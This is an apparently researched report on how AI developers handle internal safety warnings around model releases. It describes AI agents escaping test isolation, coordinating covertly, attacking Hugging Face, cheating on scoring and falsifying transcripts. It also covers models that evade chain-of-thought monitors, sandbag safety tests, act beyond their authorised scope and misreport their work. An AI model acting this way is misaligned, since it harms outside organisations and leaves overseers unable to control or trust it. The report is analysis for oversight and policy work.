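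Rules can place the burden on the developer instead. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The chapter covers only systemic risks from the most capable models, so it might well not cover a change in a chatbot's conversational style.

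Doubts can also weaken as they are passed on to the decision-maker. Model Behavior's complaint, as employees described it to the Times, was specific about what HH did wrong. OpenAI's public account reduced it to a feeling that something was slightly off. The company wrote that account after the event, so it doesn't show what the decision-maker heard in April, but if he or she heard something similar, the most worrying part was missing. The statement that users preferred HH is already a summary, so it loses nothing when it is passed on. Groups also tend to spend their time on what everyone already knows, which further disadvantages a concern that only one team understands.

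### Short testing periods

Testers had to fit their work around a set date when OpenAI first launched GPT-4o, in May 2024. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. Google planned to show new AI features on 14 May, and OpenAI scheduled its own event for the 13th. The safety teams asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move. OpenAI denies that a rival set its timetable and says only its own safety and readiness processes do.

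According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal in July 2024, testing of GPT-4o lasted one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it began. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that the week was sufficient, though "squeezed". In April, he and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

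The fallback was a sensible precaution because bad news would change the product without cancelling the event, and managers find such news easier to accept. It helped the Safety Advisory Group less, which the team warned would have little time to analyse the results. According to Kahn and colleagues, the tests were incomplete and not fully verified at launch, and the model had been judged safe only on a preliminary basis.

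Short testing periods tend to favour release, because the launch date and the competitor's plans are known from the start, while a danger enters the safety report only if somebody finds it in time. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reported that testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had up to six months and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A nine-day review might have missed them, and the report would then have listed no serious problems, as it would after a thorough review of a harmless model. But testers have learned a lot since then and might now find the same capabilities much faster.

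By April 2025, OpenAI had cut its safety reviews from months to days, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure* also described a complaint that staff ran some tests on checkpoints (intermediate versions of a model) rather than on the version the public received. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released versions and that automation had made testing more efficient. The sycophancy episode is a reason to be a little wary of the claim that the versions were nearly identical, since the changes in that episode also looked harmless until engineers combined them. But a model's tone may shift more easily than its ability to help someone build a weapon.

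After the 2024 launch, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing. Since then, the clearest change has been in what developers must document. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories must submit a safety and security report, including any external evaluations, before release. A regulator who reads it may be able to tell that the testing was thin, but a duty to report doesn't give testers more days. Launch dates still seem to put pressure on testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that executives answered a warning about security during tests by saying the tests had to move quickly for models to come out on time.

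### When the safety worry is the weaker evidence

The story of HH is well known because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had found all five slightly off, the decision-maker could have learned very little from their remark about HH, because a warning is informative only if it is more common before bad launches than before good ones.

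A quantified safety concern can also be wrong. According to Kahn and colleagues, a researcher found after GPT-4o's 2024 launch that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the tests and kept its rating of "medium" risk. Under the rules at the time, a "high" rating before launch would have stopped the release. If OpenAI is right about the flaw, it would then have withheld a useful product because of a measurement error. Outsiders can't easily check this, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with the result.

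The study with MIT found that the chatbot's humanlike voice made no difference to users' well-being, while heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. Early testers had told the voice version "I'll miss you", which raised a plausible worry about the voice and helped prompt the study. A company that acted on that worry without the data might have restricted the wrong feature.

Users can also reveal real benefits. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. One man later told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. Such stories are about as strong evidence as individual reports of delusions, so counting only one kind would be inconsistent. The backlash is harder to interpret, because people who depended on the model in an unhealthy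 way would also have protested.

Users' average preferences in an A/B test of HH had been misleading, but within about two days of the launch their complaints exposed the problem and described it exactly. That is a good argument for OpenAI's proposed alpha phase, in which a few volunteers could make the same complaints before everyone else gets the update.

OpenAI now has more safety data. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026 that, by the company's own measurements, GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o.

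Better measurement hasn't removed the conflict. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

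## What happened when AI developers went ahead despite internal warnings?

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026. As with the GPT-4o update, people with more authority went ahead despite the doubts of people close to the work. This time, the harm occurred during testing and fell on other organisations.

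### The emails and OpenAI's reply

The Times reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the exchange took place. The evidence about what followed is weaker, because it comes from employees whose claim that OpenAI added no security measures can't be checked by outsiders. They spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss the matter. According to the full article, carried by DT Next, two employees also said that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to treat its interpretation with some care but gives little reason to doubt that the emails exist.

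OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the Times quoted, he did not dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer.

It is unclear who made the decision. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. But the Times didn't say which executives answered the emails.

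The executives' reason had some merit, because tests of dangerous abilities are themselves a safety measure, and a company that runs them late has less time to act on the results. Monitoring also takes extra computing power. Still, the executives could have kept the schedule and paid for the monitoring, and the Times report doesn't suggest that they considered this.

### The attack on Hugging Face

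In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Staff had switched off some safeguards because they couldn't measure the hacking ability of a model that refused to hack. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) got past the isolation and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

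According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size, also took part.

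Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had received a task that was unintentionally impossible to solve. They looked for ways to cheat, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

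OpenAI staff had several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face did.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
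| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline, made repairs and let cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | An alert revealed suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and informed the company |

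On 27 June the responders knew that agents were behaving unexpectedly, and they could have stopped the test. OpenAI hasn't explained why they let it continue. Perhaps hacking looked normal in a hacking test. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, although two groups of staff had seen one. The tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

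This account of what staff knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. METR's remit did not cover the May incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

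### Would better monitoring have caught it?

The Times didn't report which safeguards the two employees had asked for, which tests they meant, or exactly when they sent their emails. OpenAI's timeline of the incident begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the internal service that later held the message board. The emails were sent months before July, so they may have described a gap in monitoring before anything had gone wrong.

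If the employees wanted closer monitoring of what models did during tests, it probably would have helped. OpenAI believes its current automated monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already had similar monitoring before the incident, but had focused it on staff using models for coding. Extending it to research tests was probably feasible, though it might have taken time.

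Even spot checks might have found the message board. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 4% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one from that group. The chance would have been lower in the first few hours, when only about 50 agents had joined. The transcripts were also extremely long, and METR's team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable.

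Earlier monitoring might also have changed what the models learned. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while its agents could use a message board and reach the internet. Axios reported that in some training runs, models received rewards after using methods that OpenAI hadn't intended, which can reinforce the behaviour. If staff had noticed and corrected this in May, the agents might have been less likely to cheat in July. This is harder to establish than whether monitoring would have raised the alarm earlier, because nobody has retrained the model without those rewards and compared the results.

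There is also reason to doubt that monitoring would have been enough. OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after it knew what to look for, and METR's remit did not include checking whether that system would have worked. The agents also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The model that bypassed network restrictions in September did so despite new safeguards, and a review of past activity found other cases that OpenAI's monitoring had missed.

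The June alert worked, and responders traced its cause, but the test continued. After a serious alert, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the responders would probably have paused the June test, because the suspicious activity was real. The employees' proposals would therefore have done the most good if they had included a rule about when to stop, but it isn't known whether they did.

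The deadline the executives cited also explains only part of the incident. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date depended on it. But OpenAI tested it in the same environment as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Pressure to finish testing commercial models could have left the whole environment poorly monitored, but nobody has published evidence of this.

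Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Because these companies have different managers, OpenAI's response to two emails is less likely to have been the main cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, told the Times that the company seemed to have had very bad security and sloppy training practices, and that other AI companies were not much better.

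The two employees were probably right about the gap, and closing it would probably have raised the alarm earlier. It is much less certain that doing so would have prevented the attack.

### Four ways that advice can fail

The two employees warned people who could act, and those people decided not to. Earlier disputes at OpenAI illustrate three other ways advice can fail to affect a decision, each of which calls for a different remedy.

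| Failure | Example at OpenAI | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers hear the advice and reject it | Emails about monitoring, 2026 | A veto, or a duty to give written reasons |
| Someone skips an approval step | Test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | A technical block on access until the reviewers approve |
| Someone alters the advice on the way | Claims about approval of GPT-4 features, 2022 | Reviewers send their findings straight to the board |
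| Nobody asks for the advice | Launch of ChatGPT, 2022 | A duty to notify the board before a launch |

The June alert doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The on-call staff received the evidence and made a decision, while their leaders apparently didn't know enough to ask whether it was right.

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and a major investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had approved it. The US legislators Warren and Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had at first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The reports don't identify who authorised the test, why the review was skipped, or whether anyone warned against it beforehand, perhaps because the reviewers didn't know about the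 test.

Members of OpenAI's board learned of the test late. Windows Central, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that an independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. The incident added to the distrust that preceded Altman's brief removal in November 2023.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, later testified about the India test in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that the model itself hadn't posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her argument is persuasive up to a point. Reviewing every low-risk trial would waste some time, so a sensible procedure would allow exemptions. But the people who want to run a trial shouldn't decide whether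 it is exempt, because they are the most likely to underestimate its risk.

According to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relayed a similar account from a New Yorker investigation, which reported that Toner asked for the documents and found that the most controversial features hadn't been approved.

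The two accounts agree, but both may depend on the same people's memories, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than either alone. The documents Toner requested would show whether the approvals existed, but not whether Altman had misled the directors or made a mistake. She found the discrepancy because she asked, and directors must also ask under the 2025 framework.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026). She wasn't surprised, because the board was often poorly informed and she had come to believe that Altman wasn't motivated to help it with oversight. Nothing in her testimony suggests that anyone had warned against the launch. Asking the directors for advice might not have changed anything either. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes a report that ChatGPT's safety wasn't the board's main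 concern when it later removed Altman. Still, directors can't object to a launch they don't know about, and they would have been just as uninformed if the product had been dangerous.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A later dispute concerned whether a new model could skip a safety review. In a video deposition shown at the Musk trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's former general counsel, after speaking to Altman, according to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). ForkLog, summarising The New Yorker, links the dispute to the preparations for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023.

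If Murati is right, Altman misreported the lawyers' advice in a way that would have let the model skip safety review. Her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark to a reporter, because she gave it under oath and under her own name, about a conversation she took part in. But it doesn't show that Altman knew what he told her was false, or that OpenAI released the model without a review. She also described her criticism of him as "completely management related" and did not present it as a warning that the model was dangerous.

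The trial didn't resolve whether Murati's account was accurate, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The judge told the lawyers that the case was not a trial on the safety risks of AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI argued that he had sued mainly to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

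So many of the documented cases come from OpenAI partly because the lawsuit put its current and former leaders under oath, which has not happened to the same extent at other developers. Warnings that managers ignored without visible harm are also less likely to reach a newspaper or a court. The cases therefore can't show how often developers reject good advice, or whether OpenAI does so more than its competitors. Campbell, whom Musk's side had called to criticise OpenAI's record, conceded under cross-examination that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

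## When has safety advice delayed, restricted or stopped a release?

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking, and in September it released Astra but reserved the strongest hacking functions for selected users. Later that month it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. Evidence of danger seems to have changed the release in each case, but outsiders don't know whether anyone inside the companies argued for going ahead.

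### GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Staff had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is at Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

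- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting eleven days later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official as saying OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

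On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Its experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and they weren't allowed to give it any ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that after 29 hours Astra had escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page from controlling the computer, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

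Irregular, an outside security company, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the threshold refers to "many hardened" systems, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short, but it chose the classification that required more safeguards.

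OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that demonstrate how to use a flaw). In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these requests by default and 92% with the settings of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders OpenAI has checked. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), the strongest functions went first to a small group of testers that included the US government.

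An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the release was "a certain number of weeks" late, partly because of the general pause after the Hugging Face attack and partly because the company took extra time over safety. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an original launch date, so outsiders can't measure how much of the delay came from Astra's own test results.

The limits also hinder people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI accepted that the limits would block some legitimate work. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when it tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack. The models refused, and it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead.

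### Did OpenAI follow its rule about halting development?

OpenAI's rule is to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its public statements describe a slowdown in which some work on Astra continued under tighter controls. This may still have complied with the rule, because OpenAI hadn't yet classed Astra as Critical on 7 August. Its post that day also listed new controls, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards within a day.

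Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company improvised these measures. That makes the rule weaker than it sounds, because a company can satisfy it with a hastily written list, though the list could still be good.

By September OpenAI had planned for the possibility that a criminal might use Astra to attack somebody, or that Astra might attack something without being asked. The company relied on refusals, automated filters and identity checks to stop criminals. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to trick earlier models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies also tried to get around the safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a successful bypass.

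To guard against Astra itself carrying out unauthorised attacks, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, isolated its test environments, and required Astra models to pass alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) before staff could use them. It also gave the public version a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

That monitor had a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and it could deliberately do badly in a test without getting caught. OpenAI still released the model, pointing out that these results came largely from tests in which staff had instructed it to evade monitoring. The company regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra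 layer.

This argument depends on how well OpenAI can measure good behaviour. Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, as "very worried" that Astra was underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. If a model can hide its abilities in a test, it might also be able to hide bad behaviour, which would make its good scores less reassuring. Williams may be wrong about Astra, and it isn't known whether he or anyone else raised this before the launch.

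Later evidence was mixed. OpenAI had run simulations in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The people who approved the release may therefore have viewed Astra's behaviour more favourably than they would now.

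### What the advisers recommended

According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the internal Safeguards Report informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This suggests that the group recommended release, but OpenAI doesn't state what the group recommended or whether any member disagreed.

Neither the announcement of 1 September nor the safety overview mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which could have intervened. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they secured the SSC's power to require safety measures, including a halt to a release. Version 2 of the framework gives it a less clear power. The SSC's remit is also wider than the SAG's. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by Fortune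 (2025) that it covers the whole range of safety and security issues, and the article's examples include a chatbot that harms users' mental health.

Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that on many other occasions its requests for information or data had ended up delaying a model, and that nobody had pushed back. This is probably the most direct evidence that safety advice can change a launch date at OpenAI. Kolter heads the committee and has some interest in presenting it as effective, but he gave this evidence in court. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used these powers.

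### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The New York Times also reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

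The Journal reported that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model that bypassed network restrictions on 20 September was a different one.

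The model was also commercially attractive because it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, in which customers want an agent that persists, but such an agent may also be more likely to keep going when it should stop and ask. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could withhold the hacking functions and sell the rest. Withholding only the unwelcome part of persistence would have been much harder.

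Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. So OpenAI gave up a launch but could still benefit from much of what it had spent on the model. Customers could also still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old.

OpenAI's capability thresholds don't cover honesty or obedience to instructions, so the bar Jain mentioned must have come from somewhere else. After the sycophancy episode, the company promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and this decision is consistent with that promise. But Jain's public explanation doesn't show that she had a veto, and none of these reports identifies who made the decision or states whether product staff objected.

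### Anthropic's restricted model

Anthropic initially gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. By June the group had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to a personal blog post, *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). That month Anthropic also released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Her defence of the limits suggests that commercial advice doesn't always favour the fastest launch.

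In February, two months before it restricted Mythos, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training models it couldn't control, so that commitment can't explain the restriction. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. A limited release may be easier to reconcile with this argument than a pause in training, because the company can keep developing its models and still earn something from them.

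A limited release also depends on keeping unapproved users out. The same blog post reports that members of a Discord group found the model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. The source is weak, but if the story is true, people Anthropic hadn't approved reached the model.

### What made restraint easier

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released despite its testers' unease, is a useful comparison.

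| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Released, then withdrawn | Delayed, then released with limits | Shelved |
| Threshold written beforehand | None for sycophancy | Critical, for cyberattacks | None published for honesty or staying within scope |
| Measured danger | No test for sycophancy | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Worse than its predecessor in two evaluations |
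| Recent incident | None known | Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face attack, and a network bypass eight days earlier |
| What OpenAI could still sell | The previous version | Astra without advanced hacking | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had another product to sell in all three cases, so having a fallback probably isn't enough to make a company wait. A published threshold wasn't necessary for GPT-6.1. Measurement distinguishes the cases better, since the doubters in 2025 had only an impression, while the safety staff in 2026 had test results that executives could compare with an earlier model's.

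The Hugging Face attack may have mattered as much as better tests. It gave OpenAI a concrete example of agents exceeding their instructions, which was one of the faults in GPT-6.1. But Anthropic restricted Mythos three months before the attack, so a company can show restraint without such a disaster. There are too few cases to separate the effect of better tests from that of the summer's incidents.

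### Did restraint serve other purposes?

A sceptic could say that OpenAI's caution was also good for business, because calling a model too dangerous for general use advertises how capable it is. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of cyber-defence tools as a critical revenue stream. The security teams that buy those tools would want access to a model that can break into a hardened browser. OpenAI launched Astra two days after classing it as Critical, with the slogan quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the broadly human-level AI that OpenAI was founded to build.

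The publicity explanation fits GPT-6.1 less well. Its announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and on the same day Anthropic launched a new model. Telling customers that its newest agent misreports its own work would make it harder for OpenAI to sell agents.

Legal exposure is a more plausible motive there, because a release that went wrong would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI. Fifteen state attorneys general had ordered the company to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for that week.

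OpenAI was also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. That plan could have been a reason to launch, since investors like revenue growth, or to delay, since they dislike scandals. It therefore doesn't explain much without some record of how executives weighed it.

These explanations can all be partly true. Lawsuits are one way a company ends up paying for harm to outsiders, so a developer that holds back a dangerous model for fear of being sued is responding indirectly to the danger. The motive matters mainly for predicting what the company will do when nobody is suing it or paying attention.

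Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the motives apart:

- Dated internal documents could show whether the SAG objected before lawyers or communications staff became involved. Some may emerge in the current litigation.
- Delays that the company never announced would count against the publicity explanation. The SSC's two requests are of this kind, since we know of them from testimony at a trial.
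- If OpenAI relaxes its limits on Astra after better test results, safety was probably the reason for them. If it relaxes them when a rival starts selling the same functions, market position probably mattered more.

Outside tests can establish that a model is dangerous, but they are less useful for showing why a company held it back, because the company can benefit from the publicity even when the danger is real.

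### Why the public record is misleading

The release decisions that outsiders can study are not a representative sample. The public usually learns that managers overruled a warning because an employee talks to a reporter or a lawyer obtains the documents. Companies can choose to announce that they accepted a warning. Most other decisions are not made public.

Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often managers follow safety advice, because they depend on what people disclose. Suppose a company's safety staff object to 20 releases, and managers accept 12 of the objections and delay those releases, but overrule the other 8. If four of the overruled warnings leak and the company announces only two of the delays, managers seem to overrule two-thirds of objections, although the true share is 40%. If only one warning leaks and the company announces nine delays, they seem to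 overrule a tenth.

Overruled warnings are less likely to become public when no harm follows, so the ones we know of are more likely to have been right than overruled warnings in general. Excessive caution is also very hard to detect. Nobody will find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed anyone in October, because nobody outside OpenAI could buy it. If OpenAI was too cautious, its customers lost a useful product but will never be able to prove that the caution was unnecessary.

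Safety reviewers may have some of their greatest effect before they make any recommendation, because engineers who expect an objection can fix a fault beforehand or decide not to propose the launch. The reviewers would then approve nearly everything, and outsiders could not tell their review from one that would never stop a release.

A few more leaked stories would not solve this problem, because the total number of decisions would still be missing. Kolter's two formal requests for delay could be a large or very small share of the releases his committee considered. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the SSC has required safety measures or delayed a release. A yearly count of the SAG's recommendations would also help, including how many favoured delay or restriction and how often leadership rejected them. OpenAI could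 publish these numbers without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

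## Who decides whether to step in once a system is running or in use?

Once a system is running, harm can build up while people discuss whether to stop it. By contrast, no customer could misuse GPT-6 Astra during the almost four weeks OpenAI spent working out how to release it. The first person to notice a problem in a running system may be an on-call engineer or a content reviewer, who sees only part of it and may have no authority to act. The people who lead the response may not know what their colleagues have already seen, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

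Stopping a system also causes problems that everyone notices. Staff lose a tool, a research run falls behind, or customers find that a product no longer works, and nobody can show what harm the decision prevented. OpenAI could roll back its GPT-4o update within about a day because it had an earlier version to offer instead. Stepping in is harder when there is no substitute, or when the only useful step is to call the police.

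### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian police said she had also injured about 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Over several days she had described scenes of gun violence, and an automated system had passed the account to human reviewers.

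According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police. Some urged the company to do so, but management decided against it.

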